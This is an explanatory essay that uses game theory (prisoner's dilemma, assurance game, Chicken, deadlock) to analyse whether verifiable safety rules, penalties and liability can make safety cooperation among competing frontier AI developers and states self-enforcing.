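# Whether verifiable rules can make safety cooperation among AI developers self-enforcing

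## The claim and the games it rests on

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, compete to release those systems first, and safety work takes time. Researchers in AI governance therefore ask whether competitors can agree to do that work and rely on one another to keep the agreement. One proposal is to write rules that outsiders can check, requiring reports on how much computing power a developer uses, tests of its models (evaluations) and limits on training. The argument is that each developer will follow the rules out of self-interest, as long as the others do, if a breach would be discovered and would hurt the developer enough.

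Suppose two developers, A and B, are each close to finishing a new model, and each must decide whether to spend another four months testing it for safety. Both would prefer that both models be tested, since accidents would be rarer and neither company would lose ground. But A's managers know that if they test and B does not, B will launch first and sign up the customers while A is still paying for tests. B's managers reason the same way about A, so both companies may skip the testing even though each wanted both to do it.

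Employees of these companies describe similar pressure. In July 2026, more than 1,200 of them signed an open letter, reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They describe intense competitive pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone, and ask the US government to support work on tools for pacing the whole field. Fortune (2026) stressed the need to verify that a slowdown is happening and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) added the fear that a US slowdown would cede the frontier to China. The term "prisoner's dilemma" in that headline has an exact meaning in game theory.

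### Payoffs and equilibrium

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In the games here, each developer either complies with a safety rule or breaches it for speed or profit. A payoff is a number for how much a developer values an outcome, including profit, reputation and danger. A developer's payoff is R when both comply, T when it alone breaches, S when it alone complies, and P when both breach. The running example sets R = 4, T = 5, S = 0 and P = 2. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

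| | B complies | B breaches |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A breaches** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If B complies, A gets 4 by complying and 5 by breaching. If B breaches, A gets 0 by complying and 2 by breaching. Breaching is A's best response in both cases, so it is a dominant strategy, and the same holds for B.

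A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Mutual breach is an equilibrium, because a developer that switched to compliance would drop from 2 to 0. Mutual compliance is not, because either developer could go from 4 to 5 by breaching. The two outcomes in which only one developer complies are not equilibria either, because that developer would do better to breach. The only equilibrium therefore gives each developer 2, although each would get 4 if both complied. A promise to comply does not change this by itself, because each developer would still gain by breaking it when the time came to choose.

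This is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, working with the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in early 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). The mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the story of two prisoners, each tempted to confess against the other, to explain the idea to psychologists.

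### Five games from four payoffs

The political scientist Oye (1985) points out in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* that only the order of the four payoffs matters in a game played once. A different order makes a different game. The payoffs in the table are rearranged or adjusted from the running example, and the last column omits equilibria in which players choose at random.

| Game | Order of payoffs | Example (R, T, S, P) | Equilibrium |
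|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | 4, 5, 0, 2 | Both breach |
| Assurance game | R > T > P > S | 4, 3, 0, 2 | Both comply, or both breach |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | 4, 5, 2, 0 | One complies, the other breaches |
| Harmony | R > S > T > P | 4, 2, 3, 0 | Both comply |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | 2, 5, 0, 4 | Both breach |

The usual AI illustration of the prisoner's dilemma is a race for capability. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of AI safety scenarios built on these games, includes one in which a defense minister negotiates with a rival state over autonomous weapons. If both states limit the weapons, they keep rough parity. If one limits them while the other accelerates, the state that accelerates gains a decisive edge. If both accelerate, both spend heavily on a dangerous arms race.

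In an assurance game, or stag hunt, each developer prefers to comply if the other does and to breach if the other does. "Stag hunt" is the older name, and comes from hunters who can catch a stag only together, while any one of them can leave to chase a rabbit. Adopting a new safe practice can be an assurance game. Two developers might both be glad to publish their test results, as long as neither is the only one revealing its failures. In this game, a developer breaches because it doubts that the other will comply. This is true whichever of T and P is larger, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition allows either order.

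In Chicken, each player prefers to do the opposite of what the other does. For example, two developers might both be about to connect poorly tested systems to the same power grid. Each would like to go ahead while the other holds back, but if both go ahead, each ends up worse off than if it alone had held back. In Harmony, each player does better by complying whatever the other does, so no agreement is needed. Fixing a flaw that would let thieves copy one's own model is probably an example.

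Deadlock is the game in which both players prefer mutual breach to mutual compliance. Two developers who think the risks are overblown and expect to profit from a fast market have nothing to gain from a joint rule. Oye relays a warning from another political scientist, Harrison Wagner, that an observer who sees conflict should suspect deadlock before asking why the parties failed to realize a common interest, since they may not have one.

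Breach dominates in both deadlock and the prisoner's dilemma, which differ only in whether R exceeds P. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) shows how the risk of losing everything can decide this. One round of its race game is a deadlock, with payoffs T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6. But over the whole race, unsafe play builds up that risk. Two players who are always safe expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe each expect 68 multiplied by the chance of escaping the loss. Mutual safety therefore has the higher expected payoff once the risk exceeds 9/68, or about 13 percent. Two developers with the same commercial prospects could be in different games only because they disagree about how dangerous their work is.

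*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents the contest between two economies as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side's security payoff is its own capability minus ψ times the rival's, where ψ is a positive number that measures rivalry. A side that pauses alone is worse off by this measure. If both race and each gains one unit of capability, each payoff changes by 1 − ψ. When ψ is below 1, both sides do better by racing than by pausing together, so the game is a deadlock. It becomes a prisoner's dilemma if ψ is above 1, or if one also counts the harm from AI systems that escape human control, which the formula does not include.

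The case for checkable rules depends on the fact that payoffs can also change. Oye, drawing on work by Robert Jervis, describes how a prisoner's dilemma can turn into a stag hunt when the gains from mutual cooperation rise relative to the gains from exploiting the other side. Bruns (2018) describes a further change, from the stag hunt to a game without conflict. In the running example, cutting T from 5 to 3 is enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, because a lone breach then yields less than mutual compliance. Mutual compliance becomes an equilibrium, though mutual breach remains one too.

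### Responsible development as a collective action problem

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then working at OpenAI, applied this kind of reasoning to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They define responsible development as testing a system's safety and security, assessing its social effects before release, and being willing to delay or abandon a project that falls short.

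They argue that the pressures that ordinarily make companies build safe products, namely customers, liability law and regulation, are weaker in AI. Buyers can hardly judge how safe a complex model is, regulators know little more, and much of the harm falls on people who never bought the product. Competition then raises the value of speed. When one company cuts its safety work, its expected place in the race improves and its rivals' places worsen, which gives the rivals a reason to cut their safety work too. The companies end up roughly where they would have been anyway, but with riskier systems. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they do not race to the bottom in this way. The authors think the most likely reason is that regulation and liability already make drug companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products.

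They define a collective action problem as a situation in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, yet each believes that it is in its own interest to defect. An older definition required that defection pay regardless of what others do, which they loosened to "given what we expect others will do." Their definition therefore covers the assurance game as well as the prisoner's dilemma, and the two need different remedies.

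The difference shows in their condition for cooperation. Let p be the probability that a developer assigns to the other's compliance. Complying is rational if

p × R + (1 − p) × S > p × T + (1 − p) × P.

With the numbers from the running example, this condition becomes 4p > 3p + 2, or p > 2, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1. Even complete trust therefore does not make compliance the better choice in a prisoner's dilemma, whereas a high enough p does in an assurance game.

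From this condition Askell and colleagues derive five factors that make cooperation easier:

- *High trust*: each is more confident that the other will comply (p rises).
- *Shared upside*: mutual compliance is worth more (R rises).
- *Low exposure*: complying alone costs less (S rises).
- *Low advantage*: breaching alone brings less (T falls).
- *Shared downside*: mutual breach is worth less (P falls).

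A fine for unsafe development lowers both T and P. Openness about how a company builds its systems, from publishing its decision procedures to admitting outside visitors, mainly raises p, though the authors expect it to reduce exposure and temptation too. Chicken is an exception to the list, because in that game a developer has more reason to breach as it becomes surer that the other will comply.

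Cooperation in this sense is narrow, since companies that agree on a level of safety work can still compete over everything else. The argument is also theoretical. It explicitly assumes that moving first brings at least a moderate advantage, that companies face a clear-cut choice between cooperating and defecting, and that they defect on purpose rather than through a failure of foresight. It leaves open whether an AI race produces a collective action problem at all.

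### What "verifiable" and "self-enforcing" mean

A rule is verifiable if others can establish whether a developer has complied with it. That requires a clear line between compliance and breach, and a way to see which side a developer is on. Oye gives examples from relations between states in which one or the other was missing. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about what counted as a violation of their détente agreement, so more inspection would not have settled their quarrels. In arms control, the terms may be clear, but a government still cannot detect the other's violations. A pledge to "develop responsibly" lacks a clear line. A limit on the computing power used to train a model is much clearer, but someone still has to measure how much was used.

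*Against racing to AGI* (2025) distinguishes verification, which provides information, from enforcement, which changes the violator's payoff. If everyone knows that a company skipped its tests but nobody acts on it, the company still gets T = 5. People who say that checkable rules change the payoffs are therefore assuming that someone will respond to what the checks reveal.

The two senses of "self-enforcing" differ in who responds to a violation. The strict sense comes from the economist Telser's *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (1980). Each party decides for itself whether to continue, and it stops if and only if the immediate gain from stopping exceeds the present value of what it expects to gain by continuing. No outsider enforces the agreement, decides whether someone has violated it, or imposes a penalty. The only sanctions are those the parties impose on each other, such as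 ending their own compliance. Taken literally, this rules out even an independent inspector with the power to declare a breach. An inspector who only reports seems compatible with the strict sense, since the parties still judge the report and choose how to respond.

Economists often express the same idea in terms of equilibrium. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) credit Robert Aumann with the insight of viewing a game's equilibrium points as self-enforcing agreements, although Aumann later proposed a stricter test. By the equilibrium standard, an agreement to comply in the running example fails if the developers play the game only once, because each gains 1 by breaking it. In Telser's theory, the agreement can hold if the parties expect to keep dealing with each other and a breach today would forfeit their later cooperation. An agreement that no court will enforce can still be useful. Rasmusen,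 reviewing a book on the subject, notes that it makes each party's expectations clear, which helps them coordinate and avoid disputes. Clear expectations may be most of what the parties need in an assurance game.

In the loose sense, an agreement is self-enforcing when the parties are better off keeping it once a state's penalties are included. *Against racing to AGI* considers enforceable agreements of this kind, which leave violators worse off than those who comply and so give cautious actors a competitive advantage. Such agreements work only as far as the enforcer is able and willing to act. Askell and colleagues compare two programs of industry self-regulation in the United States, the chemical industry's Responsible Care and the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Observers generally consider the nuclear program more successful, and one likely reason is that a government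 regulator monitors it and can impose real sanctions. A similar regulator could back an agreement between two developers in one country, but developers in rival countries answer to no common authority, so any agreement between them has to come closer to being self-enforcing in Telser's sense.

### The claim in five premises

The claim, then, is that verifiable safety rules can make compliance each developer's best choice, provided that the others comply. *Self-enforcing* has the strict sense from here on unless a state's penalties are expressly part of the case. The argument has five premises:

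1. Developers start in a prisoner's dilemma.
2. A breach brings the developer a loss larger than its gain.
3. Others can detect breaches.
4. Someone will keep paying for the checks and will answer breaches in time.
5. Each developer expects the others to comply.

None of these is safe to assume. The starting game is in dispute, and companies' statements support different answers. Lawfare reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in 2026 that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Taken at face value, that is a preference for R over T, as in an assurance game. Complying would then already be a developer's best response to others' compliance, and the rule would mainly serve to reassure developers that others will comply. In a deadlock, by contrast, developers would have no shared gain to protect.

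The balance of loss and gain can shift during a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two rivals racing toward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Verification reduces the pressure to race while neither rival is close. Near the end it can increase that pressure, because a laggard that learns its rival is about to succeed may rush out an unsafe system, expecting to lose everything otherwise. The paper proposes that the rivals share the prize as well as the information.

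The cost of verification also limits cooperation. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models two governments deciding whether to pause or advance their AI programs, finds that neither will pay more for verification than it gains from cooperation. In the running example that gain is R − P = 2, so a developer whose share of the cost is more than 2 does better with no agreement, however reliable the checks are.

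The claim needs all five premises to be true, so it is at most as likely as the least likely premise, and it can be less likely than that. If each premise had an 80 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five were true would be only about one in three.

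## Whether AI developers start out in a prisoner's dilemma

The first premise determines whether a rule has to deter breaches, as in a prisoner's dilemma, or only reassure developers about one another, as in an assurance game. In both games, and in a deadlock, the best response to a rival's breach is to breach, so seeing developers race does not show which game they are in. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, makes the related point that although everyone involved says they are racing, going fast may not be good for the racers even on selfish grounds. Telling a prisoner's dilemma from an assurance game requires knowing what a developer would do if it were certain that its rival would comply. That situation has hardly ever come up, so researchers have worked from models.

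### The first race model

Much of this modelling goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In its model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's succeeds, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. Here e measures enmity between teams, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

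Suppose that no team knows any capabilities, including its own, and that all choose the same s. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ/(en),

and the teams choose full safety if this number is 1 or more.

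With two teams, enmity e = 1 and μ = 1, each team takes half the possible precautions and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Each expects a payoff of 0.25 but would expect 0.5 if both took every precaution, so the race has the result of a prisoner's dilemma. With five teams and the same values of e and μ, the chance of disaster is 80 percent. Two teams choose full safety without any agreement if enmity falls to 0.5, or if μ rises to 2 so that skill counts for more than risk-taking.

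Armstrong and his coauthors also found that information about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. If both teams in the two-team example know both capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to about 67 percent, because a leader with a close rival skimps on safety to stay ahead. A check that reveals only whether a rival ran its safety tests would not have this effect in the model, but a report on computing power might, since it also shows how capable the rival is.

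### One number for risk

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reduce the question to a single inequality. Their model, published by RAND, has two countries that each choose either baseline development or accelerated development, which puts less effort into reducing risk. Baseline corresponds to compliance and acceleration to breach. Exactly one country will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. It receives a payoff A, and the other receives B. (In this model the letters stand for payoffs, not developers.)

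If both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still wins with probability x, which is less than one half. Once either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for the expected harm from misuse, loss of control or conflict between great powers. The four payoffs are therefore:

- R = 0.5A + 0.5B
- T = (1 − x)A + xB − c
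- S = xA + (1 − x)B − c
- P = 0.5A + 0.5B − c

A lone breach pays if T is greater than R. Subtracting one from the other gives the condition

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is the increase in a country's chance of coming first, multiplied by how much better it is to be first than second. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this product is larger than c, and in an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, if it is smaller.

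Let A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3. The left side is then 0.2 × 8 = 1.6.

| Shared cost | R | T | S | P | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 6 | 6.6 | 3.4 | 5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| c = 2 | 6 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 4 | Assurance game |

P exceeds S by 1.6 in both rows. The loss c cancels out of that comparison because a country whose rival accelerates incurs it whether or not it accelerates too. So although a higher estimate of the risk can make mutual compliance stable, mutual breach remains stable as well.

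This result depends on a second accelerating country adding no further risk, an assumption that Abraham and colleagues list among the model's limitations. If the second country added another 2 to the cost, P would fall below S. Each country would then do better to comply whatever the other did if c = 2, and the game would be Chicken if c = 1.

The RAND model also has a repeated version, in which the returns countries earn before AGI arrives affect whether cooperation lasts. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, starts by assuming a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. In the earlier model, a prisoner's dilemma is one of two possible results.

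### How likely a disaster has to be

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay that a philosophy teacher published on the forum LessWrong in August 2026, responds to two writers who doubt that rivals could agree to stop. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that any arms control agreement on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would be very unstable because it would be too easy to break out of. Hunter Ash argued that deterrence fails unless one puts the chance of disaster well above 50 percent.

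The essay's model has two sides that each decide whether to build superintelligence. If one side wins the race with an AI that stays under control, it gets W and the other side gets −W. If the winner loses control of its AI, which happens with probability q, both sides get −D. If neither builds, both get 0. If both build, each is equally likely to win, so W and −W cancel out and each side's expected payoff is −qD.

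- R = 0
- T = (1 − q)W − qD
- S = −(1 − q)W − qD
- P = −qD

Building alone is worse than mutual restraint when qD is greater than (1 − q)W, which rearranges to

q > W/(W + D).

The game is a prisoner's dilemma below this threshold and an assurance game above it. If disaster is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50 percent, which is roughly Ash's figure. It falls to 10 percent if disaster is nine times as bad, and to 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. For example, with W = 1 and D = 9, a side that builds alone has an expected payoff of 0.5 when q is 5 percent, but −1 when q is 20 percent.

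How bad it would be to lose affects the gap between P and S, so a side that dreads losing needs to be surer of its rival before it will hold back, even in an assurance game. It does not affect the threshold, because T and R are both payoffs for when the rival holds back.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* holds that most of the people in charge already take disaster seriously enough to be above the threshold. It reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have put the probability of an AI takeover at 10 percent or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have said only that it is above zero. These statements cover only half of what the formula needs. Whether someone is above the threshold also depends on how bad they think a disaster would be compared with how good it would be to win.

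One of the readers who raised this problem in the comments pointed out that W could equal or exceed D, since a winner might direct the resources of the whole reachable universe toward its own values. If W is three times D, the threshold is 75 percent. The same reader doubted that real leaders reason on that scale, but suggested a more personal motive: getting superintelligence quickly could let someone alive today live more or less forever. The author replied that most government officials do not consider life extension when making these decisions, though the heads of AI companies might.

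The reader also argued that losing might not be so terrible, because a rival would probably share many of one's values. This doesn't change the threshold, but it creates a deadlock at very low levels of risk, where both sides would rather race than stop. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing costs only 0.5, and D = 9. If both build, each expects 0.25(1 − q) − 9q, which is above zero when q is less than about 2.7 percent. They are in a deadlock below that level, a prisoner's dilemma between 2.7 and 10 percent, and an assurance game above 10 percent.

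The essay also assumes that the first superintelligence can stop any later one, so only the winner's system can cause a disaster. The author conceded in the comments that without this assumption the game can become Harmony. Suppose each side's system fails independently with probability q, and either failure is a disaster for both. With D = 9W, once q passes W/D, or about 11 percent, refusing to build is the best choice even if the rival builds. The game is then an assurance game only when q is between 10 and 11 percent, and above that range neither side needs reassurance about the other.

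### When only the careless developer suffers

In the models above, one side's carelessness can ruin both. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) instead assumes that an accident harms only the developer who took the risk. In each round of the race, a developer either gives up some payoff to play safe and advances one step, or gives up nothing, plays unsafe and advances s steps. Here s is a speed greater than 1, not the safety level it stood for in the first model. The first to finish takes a large prize, or shares it in a tie. An unsafe developer then loses everything with probability r.

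The earnings along the way can be ignored if the prize is much larger. Let the prize be worth 1 per round at the safe pace. Two safe developers get 0.5 each. A lone unsafe developer finishes s times as fast, so it expects (1 − r)s per round, while its safe rival gets nothing. Two unsafe developers expect (1 − r)s/2 each.

This gives two thresholds for r. Developers get higher payoffs when they all play safe than when they all play unsafe if r is above 1 − 1/s. Safe play is risk-dominant, meaning it has the higher average payoff against a rival equally likely to play safe or unsafe, if r is above 1 − 1/(3s). Developers in this model copy their more successful competitors, so the risk-dominant behavior takes over. At s = 1.5, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78.

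| Risk of losing everything | Better for the two developers | Behavior that spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 (region III) | Both unsafe | Unsafe |
| 0.33 to 0.78 (region II) | Both safe | Unsafe |
| Above 0.78 (region I) | Both safe | Safe |

Han and his coauthors conclude that only region II needs regulation, because developers in region I already play safe and sanctions in region III slow innovation that is worth the risk. Since regulators can rarely measure r early in a technology's life, they propose voluntary commitments, with penalties only for developers who make one and break it.

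The three regions only partly match the three games, because Region II contains two of them. Region III is a deadlock, since both developers prefer mutual breach. In Region II, up to r = 1 − 1/(2s), or 0.67 in this example, a developer does better by breaching alone than it does when both comply, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. From 0.67 to 0.78 it is an assurance game in which the developers tend to end up breaching, because breach is the better choice for a developer that cannot predict what its rival will do. Region I is also an assurance game, but there compliance is the better choice under the same uncertainty.

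A 33 percent chance of losing everything is very high for a commercial product. If the risk were private, most AI developers would probably be in region III, and there would be little case for a common safety rule. But Han and colleagues judge outcomes only by the developers' own payoffs, so injuries to bystanders from unsafe systems do not count. Two later studies of play in such races, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* and *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), also use private risk, so the same caution applies to them.

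### How much of the harm a firm bears

Real companies fall somewhere between these two assumptions. A company that releases a dangerous model may lose customers, face lawsuits or go bankrupt, but it cannot lose more than it is worth, and other people bear the rest of the harm. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes the main market failure in AI as companies keeping the gains from deploying unverified systems while spreading the risk across society. It recommends liability rules that would make these companies pay for rare but severe harm.

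Under the RAND numbers, the share of the harm that a company bears could determine which game it is in. Suppose that its acceleration causes a total expected harm of 8. If the company bears 10 percent of it, c is 0.8 and the company is in a prisoner's dilemma. If it bears 25 percent, c is 2 and it is in an assurance game. The game changes at 20 percent. A liability law could therefore change the game without inspections and without changing anyone's mind about the danger. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that care only about their own lost profits, and likewise notes that restraint would be easier to support if firms counted some of society's losses.

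The worst disasters would also harm the people who caused them. As *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out, a developer that wins by rushing faces the same risk of losing control as everyone else. A chief executive might ignore most of the harm from ordinary accidents and still have reason to fear an extreme one. How much this fear changes the payoffs depends on how likely the executive thinks such a disaster is.

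### Rivals who disagree about the risk

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risk, and say that differing perceptions would change the game. Suppose one developer in the RAND example believes c is 2, while a more confident rival believes it is 1. The cautious developer would comply if it expected the rival to comply. But the rival gets 6.6 by breaching alone and 6 by complying, so it will breach. The cautious developer will expect this and breach too.

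Mutual breach is then the only equilibrium, even though both developers, by their own estimates, prefer mutual compliance. One confident developer is therefore enough to produce the result of a prisoner's dilemma. Proof that the cautious developer is complying would not help, because the confident one would breach anyway. But the rule would need to change only the confident developer's payoffs, and any penalty above 0.6 would be enough.

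Estimates do differ this much. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites data from more than 2,700 researchers. Between 38 and 51 percent of them, depending on the measure, saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on the scale of extinction or permanent loss of control. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the essay's threshold is 10 percent, which would divide the field roughly in half. The comparison is rough because the essay's q is the chance that the winner of a race loses control.

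Developers can also face different games because one of them is ahead. Roussel and colleagues model two states that can pause or race toward superintelligence, where racing brings a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if the racer wins. They measure the cost of a catastrophe against the value of a safe win, which they set at 1. When the states are level, the winner takes everything and the technology is fairly certain to work, their formulas give three results:

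- If the cost is below about 1.6, both race.
- Between 1.6 and about 8.9, they are in an assurance game.
- Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

Suppose the cost is 2 and one state leads by somewhat more than a rival could make up by racing. Whatever the other does, the leader pauses, since it will probably win anyway and wants to win safely, and the laggard races, since racing is its only chance of winning. The paper calls this situation Subversion. A rule would mainly have to restrain the laggard. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and its exact figures depend on the assumed 15 percent.

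### Whether states and firms play the same game

The players in the RAND model are countries, on the assumption that they can direct their companies. But governments and companies may have quite different payoffs. A company competes for customers and investment, while a government also cares about military power. A government has a higher c because it has to deal with harm to its own citizens that a company could leave to others. But it may also value coming first much more, which would raise A − B. These differences have opposite effects, so governments could be in either game.

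Roussel and colleagues think governments are moving toward restraint, citing the open letters of 2023, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the safety institutes that followed. These are evidence that governments are concerned, but they don't show how much a government would give up to avoid the danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that the Trump administration cites the danger of losing ground to competitors as a reason against regulation. It adds that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind a rival.

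Such officials would not necessarily be in a prisoner's dilemma, because they would be comparing P with S, and P is higher in an assurance game too. *Against racing to AGI* disputes the payoffs more directly. It grants that the usual case for racing describes a prisoner's dilemma, but argues that this case overstates what the winner gains and ignores how one country's racing makes its rivals more likely to race.

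The two levels also affect each other. Two American companies might be in an assurance game because the same courts could hold both liable, while their government is in a prisoner's dilemma with China's. The companies could then want a common rule, but the government might refuse to enforce it for fear of slowing them both down.

### Developers who see little risk

The RAND model almost rules out a deadlock, since mutual acceleration is better than mutual compliance only if c is negative, which Abraham and colleagues consider implausible. But their one-shot model leaves out the benefit of getting the technology sooner. If c is 0.5 and mutual acceleration brings each developer earlier revenue worth 1, then mutual acceleration is worth 6.5 to each, compared with 6 for mutual compliance, and the game is a deadlock.

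*The Tragedy of Productivity* observes that a developer that sees a serious risk can take the same view if it is confident of winning. Suppose a developer believes it has a 90% chance of winning an unrestrained race but only a 50% chance under a rule. Even with c = 2, it expects 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 − 2 = 7.2 from the race and only 6 under the rule.

Checking cannot persuade such a developer, because proof that its rivals are complying only shows that they have slowed down. A government could force it to comply with a large enough fine, but the agreement would then not be self-enforcing in the strict sense. The developer in the last example would join willingly only if it received a payment of more than 1.2 or had reason to believe that the risk is greater than it thought, perhaps after a serious accident.

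## How a rule with a penalty changes the game

The second premise is that a breach costs a developer more than it brings in. Suppose an outside enforcer, such as a government regulator, discovers each breach with probability d and then fines the developer F. A developer that breaches expects to lose dF, whatever its rival does. Its payoff from breaching alone falls from T to T − dF, and its payoff when both breach falls from P to P − dF. R and S do not change. The probability d depends on what inspectors can measure, but the calculation can start by taking it as given.

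### How large the penalty must be

In the running example, if its rival complies, a developer gets 4 by complying and 5 − dF by breaching, so it prefers to comply if dF is above 1. If its rival breaches, it gets 0 by complying and 2 − dF by breaching, so it prefers to comply only if dF is above 2.

| Expected fine (dF) | R | T − dF | S | P − dF | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 0 | 1.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
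| 1.5 | 4 | 3.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Assurance game |
| 2.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Compliance is dominant |

If the expected fine dF is below 1, both developers still breach, and the fines only reduce their payoffs. At dF = 0.5, for example, each gets 1.5 instead of 2. Between 1 and 2, they are in an assurance game, so each will comply only if it is confident enough that its rival will too. Above 2, each developer does best to comply even if it is certain that its rival will breach, so both comply, neither pays a fine, and each gets 4.

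For other payoffs, the two thresholds are T − R, the amount a developer gains by getting ahead of a rival that complies, and P − S, the amount it loses by being the only one to comply.

If the enforcer finds half of all breaches, the fine in the running example has to exceed 2 to reach the lower threshold and 4 to reach the higher one. If it finds only a tenth, those minimums rise to 10 and 20. A company cannot pay more than it is worth, so heavier fines can't always make up for weak detection. The calculation also assumes that managers treat a 10 percent chance of losing 20 like a certain loss of 2. Managers who expect to leave before the fine arrives will probably give it less weight.

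Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives an equivalent condition for a state that has signed an arms control treaty. The state complies if its chance of escaping detection is below 1/(1 + gain/loss), where the gain comes from an undetected violation and the loss from a detected one. With F = 5, a developer whose rival complies gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses a net 4 from a detected one, so it complies if its chance of escaping detection is below 80 percent. This is the same condition as dF > 1. Avenhaus's model has only one inspected party, so it has no counterpart to P − S, which exists only because developers compete.

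An accident that harms only the careless developer works much like a fine. If players in the race game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* must choose between always playing safe and always playing unsafe, mutual unsafe play is the only equilibrium when the risk of losing everything is below about 52 percent. Between 52 and 92 percent, mutual safe play is also an equilibrium, and above 92 percent it is the only one.

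### Penalties that lead to Chicken

A medium-sized fine creates an assurance game only if P − S is larger than T − R. This is always true in the RAND model of Abraham and colleagues, where P − S exceeds T − R by the shared cost c. With c = 1, for example, the thresholds for the fine are T − R = 0.6 and P − S = 1.6.

If R = 4, T = 6, S = 1 and P = 2, getting ahead is worth 2, while not being left behind is worth only 1. At dF = 1.5 the four payoffs become 4, 4.5, 1 and 0.5, which makes the game Chicken. A developer does better to breach if its rival complies (4.5 against 4) and to comply if its rival breaches (1 against 0.5). This could happen if the first company to skip its tests would capture a whole market, but two that skipped them would have to split it.

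One developer then breaches, accepting the fine in order to lead the market, while the other complies. Proof of compliance makes things worse here, as in any game of Chicken. A larger penalty fixes this because compliance is dominant when the expected fine is above both thresholds. A regulator that cannot tell which game it would create therefore has a reason to set the expected fine above the higher threshold.

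### When only the developers can respond

Now suppose there is no regulator, and the only penalty for a breach is the response of the developer that complied. That developer might drop its own restraint or stop sharing security research with the violator. A lone violator still loses dF on average. But if both developers breach, neither can punish the other, and each keeps the full P. For simplicity, the table leaves out any gain or loss to the developer that responds.

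| | B complies | B breaches |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 − dF |
| **A breaches** | 5 − dF, 0 | 2, 2 |

If dF is above 1, mutual compliance is an equilibrium. Mutual breach is still an equilibrium too, however large dF becomes, because P and S have not changed. Even perfect detection and a ruinous response would change only the two outcomes in which one developer breaches alone.

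The simplest response to a breach is to breach as well. If this happened early enough, it would cut the violator's payoff from 5 to 2, a penalty of 3, so a detection rate above one third would deter a lone breach. It would also raise the responding developer's payoff from 0 to 2 whenever it noticed the breach in time. If detection were nearly perfect, a developer that complied first would then lose little, but it would still get no more than the 2 it gets from mutual breach, so neither developer would have a reason to go first.

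Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar result in a model where firms choose how fast to develop AI and notice a rival's acceleration only after a delay. Joint racing is an equilibrium however short the delay, but joint restraint is one only if the firms face enough risk of disaster.

Regulation differs from voluntary agreements mainly because a regulator can fine both developers when both breach, so a large enough penalty can remove the equilibrium in which both breach. An agreement that only the parties enforce can make mutual compliance possible, but the parties still have to trust one another to reach it.

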